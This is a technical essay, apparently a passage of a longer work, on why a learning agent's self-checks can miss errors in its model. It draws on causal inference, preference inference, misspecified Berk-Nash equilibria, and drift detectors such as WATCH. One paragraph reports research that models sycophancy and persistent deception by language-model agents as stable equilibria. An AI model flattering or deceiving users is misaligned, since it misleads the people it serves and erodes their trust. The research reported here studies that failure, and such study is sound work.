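d = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|,

with the sum running over all histories. Some histories are more probable under P than under Q, and their extra probability adds up to d. The others fall short by the same total, because all the probabilities must sum to 1 in both environments. An event is therefore at most d more probable under P than under Q, and it reaches that limit only if it includes all the histories that are more probable under P and none that are less probable. Raising an alarm is such an event. If P is the true world and Q is the agent's model, the alarm rate in the true world is at most the false-alarm rate plus d.

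Suppose the agent's model is correct except that it rules out an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step. The distance after n steps is the chance that the accident has happened at least once, or 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The table applies this to a check with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Steps | Distance | Upper bound on alarm rate | Alarm rate of the best possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
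| 100 | 0.010 | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.950 | 100% | 95.3% |

The best possible check raises an alarm in every run with an accident and in 5% of the others. Even this check gives no real warning, because the agent's model could equally well have produced everything recorded before the accident. If the accident destroys the agent or harms someone, the alarm comes too late.

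Small errors that affect every observation are easier to find. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51 and the model assigns 0.5, the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the tosses is about 0.08 after 100 tosses and 0.68 after 10,000. For equivalent environments, the distance stays at 0 regardless of the number of observations.

### What a safe record rules out

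An agent that has never seen an accident can still put an upper limit on the probability of one. If an accident has probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of n safe steps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this chance equal to 0.05 to find the upper 95% confidence limit, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

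This is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. After 1,000 safe steps, the rule puts the upper limit on the hazard at about 3 in 1,000 per step, 30 times the hazard in the example above. An agent would need about 30,000 safe steps to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

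The rule's limit applies only to accidents that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an agent detects only half of its accidents, the limit on its total accident rate doubles to about 6/n.

The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using it to assign frequencies to drug side effects can make some unobserved effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later decisions. Suppose an agent has tried one action 300 times without an accident and another 2,000 times with ten accidents. The upper limits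 on the accident rates are about 1% and 0.85%, so an agent comparing them would choose the second action, which it knows causes accidents, even if it had good reasons to think the first was harmless.

Priors meant to express ignorance don't give a single answer either. After 1,000 safe steps, a uniform prior for the hazard gives a 1 in 1,002 chance of an accident at the next step, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 2,002. The paper on zero numerators therefore recommends putting all available information about the hazard into the prior.

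### Grue emeralds

The rule of three assumes that the hazard stays the same, so a safe record gives no information about a hazard that begins tomorrow. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general form of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains with emeralds. For some future time t, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

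Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a time depends on the language we start from, so mentioning a time is not enough to show that the word is artificial. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, which also mentions a time.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this does not solve the problem. Even if Goodman's answer correctly describes how people choose predictions, it provides no further evidence about emeralds. An artificial agent has no such history of its own unless it learned from people, so its designer's choice of variables may play the same role.

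If emeralds are grue and the agent's model class contains only "all emeralds are green", no self-check can detect the error before t. The first emerald observed after t will reveal it, but too late for an agent that has to bet on that emerald's colour.

### Watching a treatment and giving it

In other cases, waiting does not help, because an agent that learns by watching others may never discover what would happen if it acted itself. Suppose medical records show that half of all patients took a treatment, and that half recovered both among those who took it and among those who didn't. Treatment and recovery then divide the patients into four groups of equal size. The last two columns of the table show two possible worlds, based on an example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021).

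| Took the treatment | Recovered | Recovers if treated, world 1 | Recovers if treated, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

Treating everyone would lead to a recovery rate of 50% in world 1 and 75% in world 2. The worlds differ only in what the treatment would have done for people who went untreated and did not recover, which the records cannot show. An agent could tell the worlds apart by assigning the treatment at random, but not by collecting more records of the same kind.

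In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable from other variables and hidden random factors. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every such model, there is another that gives the same probabilities to all observations but predicts a different effect for some intervention. If the observed variables in the first model depend on each other, one can build the second by making them all depend on a single hidden cause instead.

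Their causal hierarchy theorem also shows that even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions almost never settles all questions about what would have happened to someone who was treated differently. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) similarly prove, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a meagre set of models. Belot also used meagre sets to describe how rarely forecasts are calibrated. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) likewise finds that a gap between observational and interventional information remains even with infinite observational data.

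The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug raises their survival rate from 70% to 100% but lowers the other patients' rate from 30% to 0%. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. A model can predict survival in the records perfectly and so pass its self-checks. But an agent that mistook the 74% for the effect of the drug would treat everyone and make survival less likely.

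Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a model in which the drug has no effect but the records are exactly the same. In that model, 44% would survive whatever the agent did.

### Behaviour without known preferences

An agent that can predict what a person would do in every situation may still be unable to tell what that person wants. It would have to separate the person's reward function, which represents what they want, from their planner, the process that turns what they want into actions, including any biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

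Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. This fits at least three explanations:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To drink coffee | Always picks the best option |
| To avoid coffee | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Drinks coffee whatever they want |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so a self-check that passes one passes the others. But an agent that accepted the second would try to help by hiding the coffee.

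Some ambiguities about preferences are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. If people always acted optimally, watching them in enough different environments could distinguish reward functions that look alike in one environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse because the person may be irrational in unknown ways. An agent's regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the agent chooses, some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible in that environment.

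The robots of Bobu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity only because their designers assumed that β is positive in the formula for demonstrations, e^(−β × cost). The formula gives the same probabilities if β and the cost both change sign, so a person who noisily seeks low costs looks exactly like one who has the opposite objective and noisily chooses against it.

### What can break the tie

A common reply is that agents should prefer simpler hypotheses. Suppose an agent initially considers "all emeralds are green" a thousand times as probable as "all emeralds are grue". After a million green emeralds before time t, the ratio is still a thousand to one, since both hypotheses gave every observation the same probability. The agent can use its preference for simplicity to choose which hypothesis to act on, but the data have not tested that choice. The choice is sensible if simple environments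 are more common than complicated ones, as measured in the agent's own language. In a language where "grue" is a basic term and "green" has to be defined from it, the grue hypothesis is the simpler one.

In causal problems, simplicity sometimes helps. In world 2 above, the treatment has an effect, but treated and untreated patients recover equally often because of an exact coincidence. Researchers often assume that such coincidences do not occur, which would favour world 1. In other cases, the candidates are equally simple. In a system of three lights, for example, A and B might be in the same state 90% of the time, as might B and C, with independent mismatches. Perhaps A controls B and B controls C, or perhaps C controls B and B controls A. Switching A on would light C 82% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, but someone who only watches the lights could not tell the two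 systems apart.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can give the wrong account of their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing the sign of both takes very little extra code, so the explanation that a person wants coffee is about as complex as the explanation that they want to avoid it but act against their own wishes. Degenerate explanations, such as a planner that ignores its reward, are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic account more complex, but they do not prove it. Their other results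 assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly.

An agent can also act without deciding between the candidates, by choosing an action that is acceptable under all of them. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does this when it avoids an untried event that might end all reward. The method works only if the agent's model class includes the dangerous candidate and the agent assigns it enough probability to take it into account. It helps little when the candidates are a reward function and its negative, because any gain under one is an equal loss under the other.

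To tell these environments apart, the agent needs information from outside its record. A wiring diagram would show which light controls which, provided that the builders followed it and no hidden wire connects the lights. Records from earlier machines can help with a rare hazard. If those machines had one accident in 10,000 steps, pooling those steps with the agent's 1,000 safe ones gives an estimated hazard of 1 in 11,000. This assumes that the new machine is as dangerous as the old ones, which 1,000 safe steps can hardly test. A trusted reference can expose a sensor bias that a Kalman filter's innovations do not reveal.

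A mentor's warning can also help. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its environment contains a hidden hazard. The mentor would give a warning in 90% of environments with the hazard and 5% of those without it. A warning raises the agent's estimate to 15%, and no warning lowers it to 0.1%. The agent has to assume these rates because it can't check them against its own record, which is equally probable with or without the hazard. The mentor must also know something about the environment that is not in that record. A warning based only on the record would be equally probable either way, like any other self-check.

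Asking people what they want raises a further difficulty, because their answers are also behaviour. Someone who says "I like coffee" might want coffee, or might report their wishes as badly as they act on them. To learn from the answer, the agent has to assume that people usually say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people must share such assumptions, and did not learn them from observation alone, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

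## How an agent's actions hide or expose its errors

An agent's actions determine which of its predictions it tests, because it sees only the consequences of what it does. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B, each of which yields a reward of 1 or nothing. It is certain, correctly, that A yields the reward 60% of the time. It considers only 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% as possible rates for B, but the true rate is 90%.

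The agent always picks A because A is better under every hypothesis it holds. A's rewards match the agent's forecast, so a check on its data is no more likely to raise an alarm than if its model were right. Over 1,000 choices, the agent collects a total reward of about 600 instead of 900. A Kalman filter that rejects outlying readings still receives them and could count them, but this agent never receives the readings that would be evidence against its model.

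### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists describe such situations with a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for agents whose hypothesis class may lack the truth. For a single agent, let σ(x) be the share of the time it takes action x. Let Q(·|x) be the true distribution of consequences after x, and Q_θ(·|x) the distribution under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

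K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) D( Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x) ).

The behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest K(σ, θ).

Belief also settles on the closest hypotheses in Berk's theorem, but the data there do not depend on the agent, whereas here a change in behaviour can change which hypotheses are closest. An action the agent never takes has a weight of 0, so the agent can believe anything about it that its hypothesis class allows. If the agent in the example always picks A, all five hypotheses have a misfit of 0 and A is the best choice under each, so always picking A is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

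Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learning agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random changes to the payoffs, and it does not show that behaviour always settles. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) shows that if an equilibrium action is the only best choice under every belief that best fits the action's consequences, then some initial beliefs make it the long-run outcome with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

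### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist charges either 2 or 10. It believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Actual sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the true values, a = 42 and b = 4, lie outside both ranges. Sales vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

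| | Sales at price 2 | Sales at price 10 | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Best fit after always charging 2 | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| Best fits after always charging 10 | 27 to 30 | 2 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| Equilibrium belief | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The monopolist cannot settle on either price. If it always charged 2, its best-fitting hypothesis would predict revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it would switch. If it always charged 10, it would come to think that 2 was better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one, while believing that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which makes the two prices look equally good. The monopolist does not need to randomise deliberately, since small changes in its payoffs can determine which price it charges.

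In this equilibrium, the monopolist's average revenue is 66.7, exactly what it expects, because the best-fitting value of b makes the two equal. A self-check on average revenue would therefore keep passing. A check on sales at the high price would quickly fail, because the monopolist expects to sell 6.7 and sells about 2, a shortfall of nearly five standard deviations. The equilibrium misfit is about 0.52 per period, so by the limit that Agrawal and colleagues proved, a sequential test with a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least nine periods on average to refute the model class.

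### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's actions are also optimal given its beliefs, but those beliefs must be exactly right about the consequences of the actions it takes. They may be wrong about the consequences of other actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming whenever the hypothesis class contains the truth.

The monopolist's forecasts are wrong at both prices it charges, so its equilibrium is not self-confirming. The agent that always picks A is in a self-confirming equilibrium, even though its model class does not contain the truth. A self-check can help only when the smallest misfit is above 0, as it is for the monopolist. Evidence against the class then builds up, and a suitable test can find it. With a misfit of 0, as for the agent that always picks A, the real world is observationally equivalent to the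 agent's best hypothesis.

### Whether experiments break the trap

A patient agent might try B to learn more about it. Suppose the agent gave a 1% probability to B paying 90% of the time and a 99% probability to B paying 50% of the time. Trying B ten times would lower its expected payoff by about 1, but with 10,000 choices still ahead, it would expect to gain about 11 from what it learned. But the original agent is certain that B pays at most half the time. No result could make it prefer B, so it expects to gain nothing from trying B, however patient it is.

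A designer could force the agent to experiment. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, study agents whose actions also affect the situations they face later, and define a perfect Berk-Nash equilibrium for agents that experiment. They require the agent to take every available action with probability at least ε in every situation, find the equilibria, and let ε shrink to 0. Behaviour that remains in the limit is robust to small amounts of experimentation.

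They also require exhaustive learning, meaning that the agent expects that nothing it could do would change its belief. This matters because an agent that treats its belief as final can overvalue an action. In one example, an agent can pay for the chance to make a risky investment later. If it holds its belief fixed at 50%, it expects the investment to return 1.5. But in the situation it reaches, it will always learn that the risky investment is worthless, and it will have to settle for a safe one that returns 2/3.

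Experiments can remove some errors. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an investor never invests because it believes investing has no effect on income. Its record cannot contradict this belief, but small forced investments would. Even then, the investor would invest too little. It saves most when it has little urgent need to spend, and does not realise that investments are less productive at those times. Its returns therefore make investing look less useful than it is.

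Forced experiments do not change the behaviour of the agent with options A and B. As B keeps paying out, the agent's belief about B's payout rate moves to 0.5, the highest rate in the class, which is still below 0.6. Always picking A is therefore also a perfect Berk-Nash equilibrium.

The experiments do provide data for a self-check. The divergence of a 50% forecast from the true 90% is 0.368 per try, so a test at the 1% level needs at least 12.5 tries of B on average. If the designer makes the agent try B in 1% of its choices, reaching that number takes about 1,250 choices. The alarm would show that the model class is wrong, but updating within the class would still not lead the agent to choose B.

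### Wrong models that outlast better ones

An agent could also compare its model with a rival. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), the economist Cuimin Ba studies an agent that learns by Bayes' rule within one model, but switches to a rival if the Bayes factor passes a fixed threshold above 1. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed outcomes under the rival divided by their probability under the current model.

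The rule would work for the monopolist. If the monopolist compared its model with one that had the true demand curve, the Bayes factor would pass 20 after an average of about 15 periods at the low price, and usually after a single period at the high price. But if the agent that always picks A compared its model with the true one, the Bayes factor would stay at 1 forever, because both models give A's payouts the same probability.

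A rival model that contains the truth can even do worse. If it starts with all payout rates for A equally probable, its Bayes factor after 1,000 choices of A with 600 payouts is about 1/26, because it initially gave much of its probability to rates that turned out to be wrong.

In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), each generation of agents learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions spread. The paper shows that an equilibrium can resist a new model that fits the equilibrium data better, if that model leads to actions with lower payoffs. It also characterises which equilibria resist small changes to the model, and which resist dropping a qualitative assumption, such as independence between two variables.

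Suppose everyone chooses an option that pays 60% of the time but believes it pays 50% of the time. A new model gets this rate right but wrongly implies that another option pays 70% of the time. Its users switch to that option, which actually pays 20% of the time, and the new model dies out. An agent that replaced its model after an alarm could make the same mistake, because a good fit to old data does not show that the new model is right about new actions.

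In games, players with a wrong model can also earn more than players with the right one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) calls an established model stable against a new model if the new model's users earn no more than the established model's users whenever the new model's users are sufficiently rare. He and Libgober construct a new model whose users believe that the outcome depends only on their own strategy.

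Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both understand this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one of them is a newcomer that believes the price is 6 minus half its own output, so it produces 6. Its opponent, which understands the market, responds by producing 3. The price is then 3, exactly as the newcomer predicted, and the newcomer earns 18 instead of 16, even though its model of the market is wrong.

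He and Libgober also find conditions under which a newcomer can displace the correct model only if it learns from data rather than holding a single fixed belief. They also describe cases where each model's users earn more than the other's when their own model is common.

These gains come from how other players respond. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) notes that, for a single agent in a fixed environment, learning with a wrong model never leads to higher long-run welfare than learning correctly, and gives an upper bound on the loss. But an agent that interacts with others cannot treat high earnings as evidence that its model is true.

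### Caution that comes and goes

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that fears that none of its models is correct and hedges against this. The concern fades if one of its models explains past observations well. The agent's long-run behavior depends on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with its models. It may act on its average belief as an ordinary Bayesian would, judge actions by their worst case, or guard against departures from its models while treating larger departures as less plausible.

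Lanzani shows that this changing concern naturally leads to cycles of behaviour, and applies the result to monetary policy. A cycle could arise, for example, if a cautious agent avoids the actions whose results its model predicts badly. Its recent data then fit the model well, so its concern fades and it returns to those actions, which brings the misfit back. Measured misfit may therefore fall only because the agent is avoiding the actions its model predicts badly.

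### Misspecified equilibria in language-model agents

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply these ideas to agents built on large language models. They call a set of actions self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits data from actions in the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to such a set. For the agent with options A and B, only A is rationalizable. Both of the monopolist's prices are rationalizable, because each looks best after a long run of the other.

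Xu and colleagues use a theorem from later work by Esponda and Pouzo, which shows that every action an agent keeps returning to is rationalizable. The theorem assumes that the agent is a Bayesian learner, that its choices become optimal given its beliefs, and that those beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting hypotheses. Xu and colleagues use this framework to model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In their model, sycophancy can become a stable equilibrium or part of a cycle, depending on the rewards. They also derive conditions under which deception persists regardless of the real penalties.

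These proofs concern idealised learners, but Xu and colleagues claim that misspecification also explains persistent failures in deployed systems. They report finding the patterns they predicted in experiments on six model families, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek. This is some evidence that the theory describes how such systems behave, but behaviour alone does not show what hypotheses a language model holds, or whether it holds any in the sense the theorem requires. Training that directly rewards agreement would also produce sycophancy, even in a system with no model of the user.

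One proposal is to design an agent's hypothesis class so that no belief it can hold justifies unsafe behaviour. The agent that never tries B shows that missing hypotheses can effectively prevent an action. This would protect people if B were dangerous, but here it only keeps the agent from a better option. Nothing in the agent's record distinguishes the two cases.

### Harmful tests and a mentor's data

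An action that would expose an error may also do harm. Suppose that every hypothesis in an agent's class puts the risk of an accident each time it tries some plan at 1 in 1,000 or less, but the true risk is 1 in 20. The agent will on average have its first accident on the 20th try. After 19 safe tries and one accident, even a gambler who knew the true risk would have evidence of only about 19 against the class, short of the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. Forcing the agent to experiment would therefore cause accidents for the sake of evidence. A pessimistic agent that avoids the plan will not learn how dangerous it is.

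Deference can provide some of the missing evidence. If the agent hands control to a mentor who knows that B is good, the mentor will choose B, and the agent will see it yield rewards far more often than any of the agent's hypotheses allow. But if the mentor also prefers A, the agent learns nothing about B.

A mentor's record can mislead an agent that cannot see the reasons for the mentor's choices, just as the medical records made a harmful drug look useful. If the mentor takes a mountain road only when it is dry, the mentor's safe trips do not show that the road is safe when it is wet.

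Deferring can even make an agent's forecasts about its own plans less accurate. If the monopolist hands over to a mentor who always charges 2, the better price, the mentor's sales fit the hypothesis a = 40, b = 3 perfectly, so a self-check on recent data passes. As those sales make up more of the record, the monopolist's forecast of revenue at a price of 10 rises from 66.7 towards 100, although the true figure is 20. If it takes back control because its model now seems to fit, it will charge 10.

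## Distribution shift and a wrong hypothesis class are different faults

If the monopolist goes back to charging 10 after a long run at 2, its data will change. This is a distribution shift, a change over time in the process that generates the data. Here the input (price) changes but the output (sales) depends on it as before, which statisticians call a covariate shift. In a concept shift, the relation between input and output changes, as it would if customers began to buy less at every price.

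The monopolist's hypothesis class is also wrong, but an agent can have either fault without the other. Suppose an agent predicts an output y from an input x, and its class contains every straight line. The true average output is either 2x, which is in the class, or x², which is not, and the outputs have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent fits a line to readings with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, then uses it either in the same range or for x between 2 and 3. The table gives the fitted line's root-mean-square error after 100 and after 10,000 readings from the original range.

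| | Inputs stay between 0 and 1 | Inputs move to between 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is the line 2x | Neither fault: 0.014, then 0.0014 | Shift only: 0.071, then 0.0071 |
| The truth is the curve x² | Wrong class only: 0.077, then 0.075 | Both faults: 4.2, then 4.2 |

After 100 readings, a distribution shift alone and a wrong hypothesis class alone cause errors of about the same size. After 10,000 readings, the error from the shift has fallen by 90%, while the error from the wrong class has hardly changed.

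A concept shift fits the table less neatly. If the true slope changes from 2 to 3, no fixed line describes the whole record, so a class of fixed lines is strictly wrong. But the class contains the right line for each period, so an agent that discards the data from before the change can recover.

### What more data can cure

When the class contains the truth, an agent facing a covariate shift needs no special method. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, under certain conditions, no method beats an ordinary maximum likelihood fit to the old data by more than a constant factor. Their bound on the extra loss is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of readings, and I_S and I_T measure how much information a reading from the old and new inputs, respectively, gives about the parameters.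 For the line, the trace is 2 without the shift and 50 with it, so the average squared error is 25 times as large. Adding ten readings from the new range would cut the typical error there from 0.071 to 0.029.

New readings also reduce the error of an agent with the wrong class, but they can't eliminate it. If the agent fits a new line to many readings between 2 and 3, its error there falls from 4.2 to 0.075 and no further, and the new line is off by 4.2 in the old range. A line fitted to equal amounts of data from both ranges is typically off by 0.58. If only the inputs have shifted, a mentor can supply some outcomes from the new range and the agent can carry on. If the class is wrong, someone has to add curves to it, or the large errors will return whenever the inputs move again.

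If the new inputs overlap the old ones, the agent can also give more weight to old readings whose inputs have become more common, as Shimodaira proposed in 2000. Suppose the inputs move to the top tenth of the old range. The line fitted to all the data from the curve is typically off by 0.12 there. Weighting keeps only the readings from that tenth and, if there are enough of them, reduces the misfit to less than 0.001. This correction is unnecessary when the class contains the truth, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains. *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses that property to test linear models. In the example, the ordinary line predicts an average output of 0.78 in the top tenth and the weighted line predicts 0.90, whereas the two would agree apart from noise if the truth were a line.

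*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that the two faults together can cause a larger error than the original misfit suggests. Suppose a class has two predictors. One is off by 0.1 everywhere. The other is exactly right for 96% of inputs and off by just under 0.5 for the rest. The second has a slightly lower average squared error, so an ordinary fit selects it, however much data there is. If all the inputs then come from that 4%, the second predictor's average squared error becomes 25 times as large.

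Amortila and colleagues avoid this by comparing predictors only where their predictions differ substantially. In the example, that leaves the bad 4%, where the steadier predictor does better. Their guarantee requires that some predictor in the class be close to the truth everywhere and that the old data cover the new inputs. Neither condition holds when the line is applied to inputs between 2 and 3.

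### What each detector tests

An exchangeability martingale is a running bet that the order of the data matters. An out-of-distribution score measures how unfamiliar an input looks. A predictive test compares outcomes with forecasts. The table shows whether each should raise an alarm in the example, ignoring false alarms due to chance.

| Detector | Neither fault | Shift only | Wrong class only | Both faults |
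|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability martingale on inputs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exchangeability martingale on forecast errors | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution score | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predictive test | No | No | Yes, with a suitable statistic | Yes |

When the hypothesis class is wrong but the distribution has not shifted, a predictive test on the average error passes, because the fitted line is too high in the middle of the range and too low at the ends, and these errors cancel. In the middle third, the outputs are on average 0.074 below the line. With 100 readings, about 33 fall in that third, and the gap is more than four standard errors.

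When both faults are present, a single outcome is enough to reveal a problem, since the line typically misses by about 40 times the noise, but the agent has to wait for that outcome. Input-only detectors can give a warning beforehand, though they give the same warning when the line is right. Running an input detector alongside a good predictive test would distinguish all four cases.

### Exchangeability martingales

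To test whether data are exchangeable, the agent gives each observation a strangeness score, such as the size of its forecast error. It then ranks the newest score among those so far, as PITMonitor does with its transforms. The conformal p-value is the fraction of scores at least as large as the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets against that even spread. A simple bet on small values multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p. If a change makes every error so large that p stays near 0.05, each bet multiplies the wealth by about 1.45, and it passes 100 after 13 observations.

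The gambler must bet using only the p-values. A single account that uses the full data has no power here (*Betting on Moments*, 2026), just as it had none against the class of all coin biases. Discarding information can restore power, and so can using an e-process.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using such martingales to decide when to retrain a model. In one experiment, three of them began to rise sharply soon after a shift and reached about 10⁷⁰. They grew fastest for the prediction method whose accuracy fell most after the shift.

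Like PITMonitor, these tests compare new data only with old data, so an agent that fits a line to a curve passes as long as its errors stay the same. An alarm also doesn't prove that the world has changed. The alternating coin can trigger one because the order of its tosses matters, even though its rule never changes, and Han and Qu's monitor fired even on stable data.

### WATCH

A covariate shift can also change the size of an agent's errors without making its model worse, because some cases are easier to predict than others. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) designed *WATCH* to tolerate such shifts. Their example is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If its patients become younger, its errors may shrink, since young people's risk varies less. An ordinary martingale on the errors would still raise an alarm. WATCH works as follows:

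1. The main martingale bets on the conformal p-values of the forecast errors.
2. A second martingale looks only at the inputs. When it passes a threshold, adaptation begins.
3. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale then weights the old errors accordingly when it ranks a new one.
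4. If the main martingale still passes its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm to retrain the model.

Suppose half the earlier patients were young, with errors below 1, and half were old, with errors above 1. If only young patients now arrive, every unweighted p-value is above 0.5, and a gambler who bets on large values would turn 1 into 100 after about 22 patients. If the errors of the old patients get a weight of 0, the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 again, and the gambler gains nothing on average.

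Prinster and colleagues tested this on data about medical spending, superconductors and bicycle hire, with a covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 test points. The shift was harmless because the prediction intervals still contained the outcome at least 90% of the time, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised needless alarms on all three data sets, while WATCH avoided them.

On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many needless alarms as the ordinary martingale. It averaged 7.3 compared with 25.4 for handwritten digits, and 12.2 compared with 34.3 for small photographs. However, it missed slightly more of the changes in these two tests. On the most severely corrupted photographs, it missed fewer changes than the ordinary martingale and took an average of 130 observations to detect the change, compared with 170.

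In the three tabular data sets, WATCH detected concept shifts after an average delay of 121 to 183 observations, while a sequential test of how often the intervals missed took 514 to 985. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so weighting helps tell shifts apart but doesn't speed up detection.

WATCH also uses the two martingales to infer a likely cause. If both raise an alarm, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to. If only the main martingale does, it diagnoses a concept shift. When the inputs and their relation to the outputs change together, this rule would attribute the alarms to the change in inputs alone.

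WATCH can also raise an alarm because its own classifier has the wrong hypothesis class. In one simulation, a straight boundary could not separate the old inputs from the new ones. WATCH estimated the weights badly and raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries. It adapted to the same shift when it used a neural network.

WATCH would falsely reassure the agent that fits a line to a curve when the data distribution has not shifted. Its intervals would be wide enough to contain 90% of outcomes overall, because they are based on the line's actual errors, but they would contain only about two thirds of outcomes at the very ends of the range.

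### Out-of-distribution scores

Whether an input detector catches a shift depends on the information it uses. Many detectors for images use the internal features of a classifier trained for another purpose, or that classifier's confidence in its answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises both approaches. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it never had to learn what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes.

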